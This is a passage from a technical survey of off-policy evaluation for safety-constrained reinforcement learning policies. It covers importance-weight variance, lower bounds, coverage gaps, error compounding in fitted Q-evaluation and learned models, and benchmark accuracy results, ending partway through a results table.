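Evaluators may not be able to detect the problem from the log either. They usually compute the effective sample size from the recorded weights, as (ΣW)²/ΣW². This estimate cannot fall below 1, even when the true value is 0.001, and it is too high when the log lacks the episodes with the largest weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance of the weights rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32.

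### A lower bound for unbiased estimators

A cleverer estimator can remove only part of this noise. Jiang and Li prove that, for a single episode, the variance of any unbiased off-policy estimator is at least:

Σ_{t=1}^{H+1} E[ W_{t−1}² × Var(V(s_t)) ]

With n episodes, the bound is this sum divided by n. W_{t−1} is the weight of the actions taken before state s_t, with W_0 = 1, and s_{H+1} is the final outcome. The variance term measures how much the expected total cost varies because of chance in the step from the previous action to s_t. The variance from chance events late in an episode is therefore multiplied by nearly the full product of squared ratios.

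Suppose that each 20-decision episode ends in an accident with probability 0.1, whatever the vehicle did before. Only the last term of the sum is then above zero, and it equals 584 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 53. With 10,000 episodes, any unbiased estimator has a standard error of at least 0.07, about the same as from 17 episodes of the target policy, even though the log contains about 1,000 accidents. Someone who knew that the actions made no difference could average the logged outcomes and get a standard error of 0.003. That is below the bound because the bound applies only to estimators that must also work when the actions matter.

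The proof assumes finitely many observations and actions, no discounting, and a reward or cost only at the end of the episode. It also treats the entire history as the state, so two different histories never lead to the same state. Jiang and Li chose this setting because they think every assumption made in evaluation makes the estimate less credible. In this setting, the doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q has exactly the minimum variance.

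The bound doesn't cover biased estimators, such as a program that always returns 0.05 and so has no variance. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) closes much of this gap for large logs. Its bound also applies to biased estimators when they are judged by their worst error over all processes very close to the true one. Without the Markov property, this newer bound grows exponentially with the horizon as long as the two policies keep differing and outcomes remain random.

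### Weighting states instead of action sequences

Jiang and Xie describe a case where this exponential growth seems unreasonable. The behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, and the target policy always takes one particular action in each state. With two actions and 20 decisions, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the target policy throughout, and importance sampling gives all the others a weight of zero. But if there are only a few states, the log contains every action in every state many times, which should be enough to evaluate any policy.

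Methods such as DICE use this information. They weight each state and action by the average of the action-sequence weights over all routes that lead there, and averaging cannot increase the mean square. In the vehicle example, the mean squared weight at the second decision falls from 10.6 to 3.6. Jiang and Li prove a second lower bound, for problems where routes can merge, that uses the visit ratio instead of the product. Kallus and Uehara show that the bound for Markov processes then grows at most with the square of the number of decisions if the ratios stay below a fixed maximum.

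The gain can be very large. Liu, Tang and colleagues give an example in which the states form a circle and the two policies tend to move around it in opposite directions. In the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight is just the ratio for the current action. The same would be true of policies that move clockwise with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and their mean squared weight would be 1.375 whether the episode lasted 20 steps or 1,000.

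Estimators that use visit ratios need the state to record everything that matters for the future, as does fitted Q-evaluation. Adding past observations to the state makes this more likely, but fewer routes then lead to the same state. Kallus and Uehara note that if the state is the entire history, the visit ratio is again the product of action ratios. For very long episodes, another of their 2019 papers, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, shows that even one long recording can be enough in principle if the environment's rules stay the same, but that evaluation is feasible only for target policies close to the behaviour policy if the rules change over time.

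The data must also contain the states and actions that the target policy visits, in reasonable numbers. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, bound the mean squared error by a multiple of

(1/n) Σ_{s,a} d(s,a)² / q(s,a)

where d and q are the shares of time that the target policy and the data spend on each state and action. The sum is 1 when the shares match, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero for any pair that the target policy visits. If the target policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, that pair alone contributes 100.

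Even exact state weights do not always reduce variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill construct a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.23 for whole-episode importance sampling, 0.27 for the per-decision version and 0.32 for state weights. The errors at the two steps partly cancel when both carry the weight of the whole episode, and separate weights reduce that cancellation. For long episodes, they prove that if the ratios are bounded, the variance with state weights grows at most with the square of the horizon. Estimating the weights adds further error.

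### Accidents missing from the log

Rare accidents would make estimates unstable even if every importance weight were 1. If an accident happens once in 1,000 episodes, a log of 500 episodes contains none with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. Any estimator that uses only observed costs then returns zero. Importance sampling reweights costs that are all zero, fitted Q-evaluation predicts zero cost for every action, and a doubly robust estimator adds a correction of zero to a prediction of zero. If the limit were one accident in 2,000 episodes, the policy would have twice the permitted rate and would still pass about 61% of the time.

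Suppose the 500 accident-free episodes came from the target policy itself. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is then the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

A rate of 0.6%, six times the true one, is therefore still consistent with the data. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without an accident. An accident-free log with an effective sample size of 17 would lower the bound only to about 16%, and that figure is a rough guide because bounds for weighted data need a more careful calculation.

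If the log does contain an accident, the weight of that episode determines the estimate. In the 20-step example, a typical episode of the behaviour policy takes the first action 12 times and has a weight of 0.002, while a typical episode of the target policy takes it 18 times and has a weight of 92. With one accident in 500 episodes, the estimated accident rate would be about four in a million if the accident happened in the first kind of episode and 18% if it happened in the second.

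Limits on the worst episodes need still more data. Tetteh and Fleming average the cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which would be fewer than two episodes at an effective sample size of 17. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates such tail averages with fewer trials when the evaluator can test parts of a process separately. It uses a pilot model to find the parts that most affect the tail and tests those more often. The method needs new trials, so it can't work from a fixed log alone.

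### Rare-event methods

Importance sampling is also a standard way to estimate the rates of rare events when the evaluator can choose which policy collects the data. Suppose a test policy has an accident in half its episodes, and each of those accidents has a weight of 0.002. With 500 episodes, the evaluator could estimate a true rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of about 4.5% of that rate. Running the target policy directly would take about 500,000 episodes to reach the same precision. In off-policy evaluation, however, the data usually come from a policy designed to avoid accidents.

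Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply this remedy to language models that act as agents. They alter the model's parameters so that it produces the rare event more often, then reweight the results. They tested the method on over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such methods deliberately cause many failures during evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For a robot or a patient, the methods can therefore be used only in simulation, where the estimate also depends on how accurately the simulator models accidents.

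Other work from 2025 tries to make estimates from a fixed log less sensitive to extreme weights. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) does this for single decisions. It replaces the average of the n weighted rewards x_i with

(1/λ) log( (1/n) Σ exp(λ x_i) )

where λ is negative, so that one huge value adds little. The result is never higher than the ordinary average. This is cautious for rewards but not for costs. With λ = −0.01, a log of 10,000 episodes with one accident of weight 3,325 would give an estimated cost of 0.01 instead of 0.33. An evaluator could apply the formula to 1 minus the cost, and the error would then be on the safe side.

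Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the probability of events worse than any recorded. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. An analyst can fit this distribution to the moderately large values and use it to estimate the probability of larger ones. *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data* (2025) combines this method with causal inference to estimate how a treatment or policy changes rare extreme events. The method needs a graded measurement, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, because a cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise doesn't distinguish near misses from safe driving.

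The fit also rests on few data points, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single extreme value can strongly influence it. The paper adds costs recorded under earlier versions of the policy, each multiplied by the ratio of action probabilities. This gives the right average cost, but the curve depends on the sizes of individual costs, and the multiplication changes those sizes rather than the costs' frequency. A recorded cost of 100 with a ratio of 1.5 becomes 150, which may never have occurred under either policy.

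## What goes wrong where the data are thin?

More episodes reduce the noise from uneven weights and rare accidents, but they add no information about actions that the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose a warehouse robot's log contains no case of reversing near the loading bay, and the target policy would reverse there twice per episode on average. Its other actions have a total safety cost of 8 per episode, and the limit is 25. Environments A and B are identical except for the cost of reversing near the bay. Each reversal has a cost of 0 in A and 10 in B, so the policy's true cost per episode is 8 in A and 28 in B.

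Because the behaviour policy never reverses near the bay, A and B produce every possible log with the same probability, however many episodes it contains. An estimator uses only the log, so its results have the same distribution in both. A check that accepts the policy in 95% of logs from A, where it is safe, therefore also accepts it in 95% of logs from B, where it is not. Making the check strict enough to accept the policy in only 5% of logs from B reduces its acceptance rate in A to 5% as well.

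Theorists measure gaps in the data with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the target policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. The coefficient is infinite if the data lack even one pair that the target policy visits. Steier notes that in this case no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions.

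One possible assumption is a maximum cost. If reversing can't cost more than 10, the policy's cost lies between 8 and 28, and the check should leave the decision open. Van der Laan and Kallus derive a general version of this bound by adding up costs until the first missing pair and assuming the maximum cost from then on. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100. If the policy has a cost of 8 before reaching a missing pair, and 10% of its discounted time comes afterwards, its true cost is at most 8 + 10 = 18. If the share is 20%, the bound rises to 28, which is too high to accept the policy under a discounted limit of 25. The share is itself an estimate that depends on how well a classifier recognises missing pairs.

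### Extrapolation

Learned functions such as neural networks and fitted lines can hide these gaps because they return a number for any state and action. Suppose a log covers only two speeds, with an average cost per step of 0.04 at 20 km/h and 0.16 at 40 km/h. A straight line through these points gives 0.40 at 80 km/h. A curve that grows with the square of the speed also fits both points exactly, but gives 0.64. Held-out records can't show which is right, because they come from the same two speeds. An engineer may have reason to prefer the curve because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but would have to know that from a source other than the log.

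These errors also affect training. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far a trained policy can exceed its cost limit, and one term in the bound is the offline evaluation error. Some training methods deliberately raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions for this reason.

### How fitted Q-evaluation passes errors back

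Fitted Q-evaluation uses extrapolated values as if they were data. The regression target for each recorded step includes the predicted cost of the target policy's next action, and the log may not contain that action. If the prediction is too low, the regression target is too low, and the next regression reproduces the error.

Suppose each regression underestimates its targets by 0.1, with γ = 0.99. The error is 0.1 after one round and 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199 after two. It reaches 6.3 after 100 rounds and approaches

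0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

A policy with a true discounted cost of 30 then has an estimated cost of 20, so it appears to satisfy a discounted limit of 25. An underestimate of 0.05 per step would be enough to lower the estimate to the limit.

The regression's errors partly cancel if they vary in sign, but they can also multiply from round to round instead of adding up. Van der Laan and Kallus give an example with six upper states and one lower state. The function class contains the true value function and has one adjustable coefficient, which is multiplied by 0.1 in the upper states and by 1 in the lower one. The upper states supply 95% of the data, but the target policy spends about 79% of its discounted time in the lower state.

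Suppose the estimate for the lower state is too high by 1. With γ = 0.95, the target for an upper state that leads there is too high by 0.95. Matching that target would raise the coefficient's error from 1 to 9.5, making the estimate for the lower state far worse. The few records from the lower state limit this increase, but the error still grows by a factor of 2.1 per round, or about 1,700 over ten rounds. The error grows this way even with unlimited data.

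### Why a correct function class is not enough

A function class is realisable if it contains the target policy's true Q, and complete if applying an exact round of fitted Q-evaluation to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that enlarging a class can make it incomplete. For example, a class that contains only the true Q is complete, because a round leaves the true Q unchanged. Adding the function that is zero everywhere usually makes the class incomplete, because a round turns zero into the immediate cost, which is usually neither zero nor the true Q.

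In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove that any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to evaluate a policy over H decisions with d features. This holds even if every policy's Q-function is linear in the features and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Under analogous conditions, ordinary regression can predict accurately from a moderate sample.

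Their proof uses a problem in which tiny errors grow at every step. In a version with eight features and 20 decisions, there are four ordinary states and one special state at each decision. The data contain only ordinary states, but the target policy starts in a special state and stays in special states throughout. One of the actions leads from any ordinary state to the next special state without any reward, so the value of taking it equals the value of that next special state. The features of the current special state are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features under this action. By linearity, its value is therefore half the sum of four equal values, or twice the value of the next special state. The value of the special state thus doubles with each step back from the end.

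At the last decision, an ordinary state yields +1 or −1. If the average is exactly zero, the target policy's value is zero. If the average is one in a million, it doubles 20 times, so the value is about 1. Unlike the warehouse robot's log, this log contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart, but an evaluator would need about 4^20 samples, or a trillion, to detect such a small difference.

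The special states are missing from the data, but the difficulty can remain even when the data contain every state and action in reasonable proportion. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that such coverage and realisability are not enough for learning a good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, proves that they are also not enough for evaluating a given policy, even from whole recorded episodes. Evaluation depends instead on coverage in a simplified model that merges states according to the function class and the data. That coverage can worsen exponentially with the horizon even when coverage of the original states is good.

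*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that sample-efficient evaluation is possible with linear classes that contain every policy's Q-function, not just the target policy's. In the table, "no" means that some problems need exponentially many samples.

| The function class contains | The data contain | Is a feasible sample enough? |
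|---|---|---|
| Q of every policy, linear in the features | every feature direction, but not every state | no |
| Q of the target policy | states and actions in reasonable proportion, in whole episodes | no |
| Q of every policy, linear in the features | states and actions in reasonable proportion, in whole episodes | yes |
| the result of every round (completeness) | states and actions in reasonable proportion | yes |
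| Q of the target policy, linear in the features | nearly the same mix of features as the target policy's next steps | yes |

Completeness helps because the regression can then reproduce each round exactly, given enough data. An exact round only averages errors over possible next states, so it can't increase the largest error. Steier warns that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. He suggests testing how well the fitted function predicts held-out steps, and treating errors that grow with the horizon as a sign that the function class is unsuitable. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that, for general function classes, even completeness doesn't always suffice for finding the best policy.

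The condition in the last row of the table is very restrictive. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, compare the features in the data with those of the state-action pairs the target policy would reach one step later. For every combination of features, the average square after that step must be less than 1/γ² times the average square in the data. With γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of only about 2%.

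### Experiments with pretrained features

The hardness proofs rely on specially constructed problems, so ordinary tasks could be easier. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, including walking robots. For each task, they trained a target policy by trial and error, along with a value network. They used the network's last hidden layer as features, which should represent the target policy's value well. They then fitted linear functions of these features to 1 million recorded steps from the target policy, plus varying amounts of other data.

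Adding data usually made the estimates worse. The table shows typical errors for least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves for the linear coefficients directly rather than by repeated regression. The true values averaged 321 for the hopping robot and 337 for the walking robot.

| Data added to 1 million target-policy steps | Error, hopping robot | Error, walking robot |
|---|---|---|
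| none | 2 | 14 |
| 0.5 million random steps | 9 | 33 |
| 1 million random steps | 13 | 46 |
| 2 million random steps | 17 | 68 |

Fitted Q-evaluation could fail completely. When researchers added 1 million steps from a weaker policy, the method's typical error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the two policies.

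These conditions were more favourable than those in most applications. At least a third of the data came from the target policy, and Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which an evaluator with only a log couldn't do. They acknowledge that importance sampling with correct weights would have worked well with so much data from the target policy. The experiments show that regression can be unstable even when the log contains plenty of relevant data, but they used linear functions of fixed features, so the exact errors may not carry over to networks trained end to end.

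### How errors compound in a learned model

Simulating the target policy in a learned model gives an estimate of its cost without repeated regression. If the model's one-step predictions were exact, the estimate would be correct apart from random variation between simulated episodes. But each simulated state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can accumulate. If a driving model overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead by a further 2 cm at each step, the simulated gap is 2 m too large after 100 steps. A policy that drives dangerously close may then never collide in simulation.

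Suppose the model sends one step in 1,000 to a state that the real environment wouldn't have reached, and that each step costs at most 1. In the worst case, every such mistake changes all later costs in the episode from 1 to 0, and the estimated total cost is too low by about 19 over 200 steps and about 370 over 1,000 steps. Actual errors are often smaller because the policy also corrects small deviations in the simulation, as when a driving policy steers back to the centre of its lane.

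Testing the model on held-out steps measures its accuracy only in states that the behaviour policy visited. Once a simulated episode leaves those states, the error per step may be much larger than it was in the test. The model's predictions for actions missing from the log also have no data behind them, so the model can't distinguish environments A and B any better than fitted Q-evaluation can.

### Evaluation without completeness

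Several papers from 2026 try to do without completeness. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse least-squares temporal difference learning when the class is only realisable. For a large enough sample of n steps, they bound the error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

V_max / (1−γ) × √( C × log(1/δ) / n )

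plus a term that shrinks faster. V_max is the largest possible discounted total. C measures how well the data cover the features that the target policy would produce in a compressed model of the environment, one that tracks only the features. All the quantities in C can be estimated from the log, but realisability remains an assumption. Suppose γ = 0.99, the cost per step is at most 1 and C = 1. A guaranteed error of at most 1 with 95% confidence would then take about 300 million steps, leaving aside the constant. When the compressed model amplifies errors, C can be far larger.

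*Q-MMR* (2026) instead builds weights for the recorded steps one decision at a time, and also assumes only realisability. In general, its analysis rules out exponential growth of the error only if the function class is also complete.

The method of van der Laan and Kallus, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, requires a class that contains the true visit weights instead of the true Q. It starts by giving every recorded state and action a weight of 1. Each round then has these steps:

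1. Weight the recorded steps and find which states and actions the target policy would reach next.
2. Mix these with the target policy's starting states and actions, in shares of γ and 1 − γ.
3. Fit new weights that express how much more often each pair occurs in this mixture than in the data.

The true weights satisfy the flow condition, so a round leaves them unchanged. An exact round moves other weights closer to the true ones, multiplying the distance between them by at most γ. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The method fits the new weights by minimising the same divergence, so the fitting step doesn't undo the progress. This avoids the mismatch between the data and the target policy's visits that can make fitted Q-evaluation unstable.

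The weights can also stabilise fitted Q-evaluation if the regression uses them to give more influence to steps the target policy would often take. In the example with seven states, this reduces the growth factor from 2.1 to 0.8, so errors shrink. In another simulation, with 10,000 recorded steps, ordinary linear fitted Q-evaluation had a typical error of about 42,000, while the weighted version had an error of 0.05. A minimax method that Uehara, Huang and Jiang proposed in 2019 had an error of 0.025, and using the new weights directly to average rewards gave an error of 0.43.

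The method assumes full coverage, true weights that are positive wherever there are data, and a class that can represent those weights without extreme values. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that estimating the weights may be at least as hard as estimating Q when there are many continuous measurements or the target policy is nearly deterministic.

### Choosing among value estimates

An evaluator could instead fit many versions of Q and select one using held-out data. The obvious test is to compare each prediction with the recorded cost plus the prediction for the next state, and square the difference. This can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state that costs 0 or a state that costs 20, and the episode then ends. The true Q is 10 at the start, then 0 or 20. Its squared differences average 100 at the first step and 0 at the second, for a total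 of 100. A wrong candidate with values of 10, then 5 or 15, averages 25 at each step, so it appears better with a total of 50.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this problem by not squaring the differences. They multiply each one by the gap between the candidate and a rival at the same state and action, then average the products. If the rival is the true Q, the gap is exactly the candidate's error. In the example, the wrong candidate has an average product of 25 at the second step, while the true Q has zero at both steps. The method subtracts a penalty for large gaps, so that bad rivals don't distort the comparison, and selects the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

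The unweighted version assumes that the errors that distinguish the candidates can be detected under the data distribution. This is always true when the data come from the target policy's own long-run behaviour, but it can fail otherwise. A weighted version removes this assumption, but needs accurate visit weights and data that cover the target policy's behaviour.

On simulated hopping robots, the unweighted method's average error in policy value rose from 1.8 on the main test set to 5.3 on one with poor coverage. Across 220 combinations of dataset and policy from four simulated robots, with 60 fitted candidates for each, its average error was 0.60 of the range between the best and worst policies' values. The closest competing methods did about equally well. If the policies' costs ranged from 10 to 60, the same relative error would be 30, which is more than the limit of 25.

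## How accurate have the estimators been in benchmark studies?

The error of an off-policy estimate is hard to measure in a hospital or on a road, because nobody knows the true value of a policy that has never run there. In a simulator, researchers can run the target policy thousands of times and compare its average return (the total reward of an episode) with the estimate from logged data.

### The Caltech suite

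Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite to find out which conditions make estimates fail. They tested 33 methods in eight environments. Four methods were versions of importance sampling, eight were direct methods such as fitted Q-evaluation and learned models, and 21 were hybrids of the two, such as doubly robust estimation. The smallest environments were graphs with episodes of 2 to 16 decisions. The largest was Enduro, an Atari racing game with pixel images as states and 1,000 decisions per episode.

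The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. They then repeated each estimate with ten random seeds and reported the relative squared error, which is the average squared error divided by the square of the true value. A score of 0.01 means a typical error of 10%, which is too large for close cases. If a policy had a true cost of 26 and the limit were 25, the score would have to be well below 0.0015 for the estimate to show reliably that the policy was over the limit.

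No method was the most accurate in every experimental condition. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each method's error was within 10% of the lowest error in a condition. MAGIC, a hybrid that blends fitted Q-evaluation with importance weighting, met this standard most often, but in only 30.0% of conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone met it in 23.7%, and the state-weighting method from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* met it in 19.0%.

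Voloshin and colleagues also used the suite to compare the effects of long episodes and large differences between policies. They measured difficulty as the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, raised to the power of the number of decisions. A ratio of 2 over ten decisions and a ratio of 4 over five decisions both give 1,024. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they increased this measure by the same amount, either by lengthening the episodes or by making the policies differ more. Longer episodes made accuracy about 10 times worse, and a larger difference between the policies made it about 100 times worse. If these factors refer to squared error, the typical error grew about 3-fold and 10-fold, respectively. Estimates can therefore be poor even for short episodes when the new policy acts very differently from the old one.

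On Enduro, no direct method clearly beat the plain average of the recorded returns, which does not depend on the target policy. If cost were estimated the same way, every new policy would be assigned the behaviour policy's average cost, so every new policy would pass if that cost was within the limit.

Voloshin and colleagues turned their results into a guide for choosing a method. Hybrids did substantially better than direct methods when the recorded state left out relevant information, and they benefited from large datasets. Direct methods often did better when data were scarce, when the environment was random, or when the behaviour policy's probabilities had to be estimated. Learned models worked well when the states fit in a small table and data were plentiful, but were among the worst direct methods for images. The guide is hard to apply because an evaluator often can't tell which of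 these conditions hold, as Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't cover logs with unrecorded influences on the decisions, or logs that lack some of the target policy's actions, because the behaviour policies in the suite had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take.

### Favourable and realistic data in DOPE

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results depend on the data. Their benchmark, DOPE, has two data regimes and consists mostly of simulated robot tasks, with 10 to 96 target policies per task.

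In the favourable regime, the data come from programs learning by trial and error, so they include failures and successes and cover many states. The target policies were learned offline from the same data, which keeps their behaviour fairly close to what was recorded. In the more realistic regime, the data come from sources such as random movement, human demonstrations or trained policies that explored little. The target policies were trained separately by trial and error, so they are more likely to reach states and actions that the data lack.

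DOPE uses absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k as its metrics. Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated and true values. Regret@k is the difference in true value between the best policy in the set and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates. Prudencio and colleagues note that assessing the cost and danger of deployment may require an absolute measure of a policy's quality, not just a ranking.

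The rank correlation between the policies' estimated and true values averaged 0.69 with favourable data and 0.25 with realistic data. If the estimated and true values followed a joint normal distribution, the estimates would put two randomly chosen policies in the right order about 75% of the time at a rank correlation of 0.69 and about 58% of the time at 0.25, compared with 50% for random guessing.

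The best method also depended on the setting and the metric. With favourable data, learned models and fitted Q-evaluation clearly beat importance sampling and DICE on all three metrics. With realistic data, fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, no method did well on absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

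Fu and colleagues plotted estimates against true returns for tasks on which the two leading methods differed. When a learned model did badly, it gave nearly the same value to every policy, while fitted Q-evaluation failed by severely overestimating the value of poor policies.

Either failure could make a safety check give the wrong result. Suppose three policies have true costs of 10, 30 and 60, and a learned model estimates them at 22, 23 and 24. All three pass a limit of 25. If each estimate were 4 higher, all three would fail. Overestimating the reward of a poor policy corresponds to underestimating the cost of a dangerous one. DOPE contains only rewards, so it doesn't show whether fitted Q-evaluation makes that error as often with costs.

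### The danger of the selected policies

Even when off-policy estimates are used only to choose policies for live trials, bad policies that are chosen do harm during the trials. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* that the usual metrics don't measure this harm.

In one example, two estimators have the same squared error (11.3), the same rank correlation (0.413) and no regret, but one underestimates some of the best policies and the other overestimates some of the worst. An operator who tries the three policies with the highest estimates will find the best policy with either estimator, but will also try bad policies when using the second.

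To capture the difference, Kiyohara and colleagues borrowed a measure from finance, the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's extra return by its risk. Their version for the k selected policies is:

SharpeRatio@k = (best true value among the k − value of the behaviour policy) / (standard deviation of the k true values)

The benchmark covered seven simulated control tasks, with ten candidate policies and 10,000 recorded episodes in each experiment. On a hopping robot, the measure that includes risk ranked the estimators much as squared error did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. On a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, the correlation was −0.20, and the best estimator differed between the two measures in all ten runs. On the same task, the risk measure's correlation with regret was −0.77, so the estimators that ranked best by regret tended to rank worst by the risk measure.

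The standard deviation is a crude measure of danger, because unusually good policies also increase it. If the behaviour policy has a value of 5, three selected policies with values of 10, 9 and 8 have a ratio of 6.1. Replacing the 10 with a 20 lowers the ratio to 2.8, although no policy has become worse. Selected policies that all have the same dangerously high cost would have a standard deviation of zero. Counting how many of the selected policies exceed the cost limit would be more informative.

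### Generating the missing episodes

Newer estimators have improved on these results, in some cases by a wide margin. Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, use a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise, in many small steps, into something that resembles its training data. Here the data are short stretches of recorded behaviour. The method works as follows:

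1. Cut the log into overlapping segments of a few steps each (eight worked best) and train the diffusion model to generate a segment from a given starting state.
2. While generating, push the actions towards those that are likely under the target policy and away from those that are likely under the behaviour policy.
3. Use the last state of each segment as the start of the next, until the episode is complete.
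4. Add up the rewards that a second network predicts for the generated steps, and average over many episodes.

With segments of eight steps, an episode of 768 steps needs only 96 segments, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate than in a step-by-step simulation.

Goli and colleagues tested the method on three of DOPE's simulated robots. For each robot, they used data from a moderately skilled policy to evaluate ten target policies. They divided values by the range between the worst and best policies, then reported the logarithm of the typical error. The table shows the errors converted back from logarithms, assuming natural logarithms. Each cell gives the rank correlation, then the typical error as a share of the range.

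| Method | Hopping robot | Walking robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.43 |
| Step-by-step learned model | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Diffusion model of whole episodes | 0.36 / 0.30 | −0.07 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.17 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.62 | −0.03 / 0.95 |

STITCH-OPE had the best score in 11 of 15 comparisons across the three robots and two simpler control tasks. Its average rank correlation on the robots was 0.75. This is not directly comparable with DOPE's figure of 0.25, because DOPE also covers mazes, robot hands and logs of human demonstrations.

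An estimator can rank policies well and still estimate their values poorly. On the running robot, STITCH-OPE ranked the policies best, but its typical error was nearly twice that of the diffusion model of whole episodes, which ranked them much less well. If the policies' costs ranged from 10 to 60, an error of 0.43 would be about 21, almost as large as a safety limit of 25. The error on the hopping robot would be about 5, small enough to reject a policy with a cost of 40 but not one with a cost of 27.

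Longer episodes still made the estimates worse. On the hopping robot, in a separate test with weaker discounting, STITCH-OPE's typical error was about 15 times larger at 1,000 steps than at 128. Part of that increase occurs because the totals being estimated are larger. With a constant reward per step, the discounted total would be about five times larger, and the error relative to that total would be roughly three times larger. At every length tested, STITCH-OPE was the most accurate of the six methods compared.

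In theory, the second step of the method should pull the generated episodes towards the target policy and push them away from the behaviour policy with equal strength. Goli and colleagues found that equal strength can drive the model into impossible movements, so they weaken the push, which leaves the episodes closer to the behaviour policy than they should be. In the one-decision vehicle example, the behaviour policy drives fast 20% of the time and the target policy 80%. Reducing the push to a quarter of its full strength would produce episodes with fast driving only 59% of the time. The estimated cost would then be 0.196 instead of 0.25, and the policy would wrongly appear to meet the safety limit of 0.20.

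Goli and colleagues also prove a bound on the method's error. The part due to bias is at most

2R/(1−γ) × κ^w × δ

Here R is the largest reward per step, κ is the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and w is the length of a segment. δ is the diffusion model's error, defined as the largest difference between the true and learned probabilities of any set of segments. The bound grows exponentially with the length of a segment rather than the whole episode, which is a large improvement on importance sampling. But a useful guarantee still requires a very accurate model. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, κ = 2 and w = 8, δ would have to be about 0.00002 to guarantee a bias of at most 1. Goli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how faithful the generated episodes are when states are complex, and that the estimates can be biased if the log lacks many of the target policy's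 actions.

### Learning from synthetic problems

Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, address a different problem, very small logs. They train a neural network, InCOPE, on thousands of artificial decision problems whose policy values they can calculate exactly. For a new problem, the network takes the target policy and a summary of the log, with visit counts, average rewards and estimated transitions, and immediately estimates the policy's value without further training.

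InCOPE was tested on 6,700 combinations of dataset and policy from four small domains, with 4 to 160 recorded episodes per dataset. The table gives the average absolute error in each domain's own units, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
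| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
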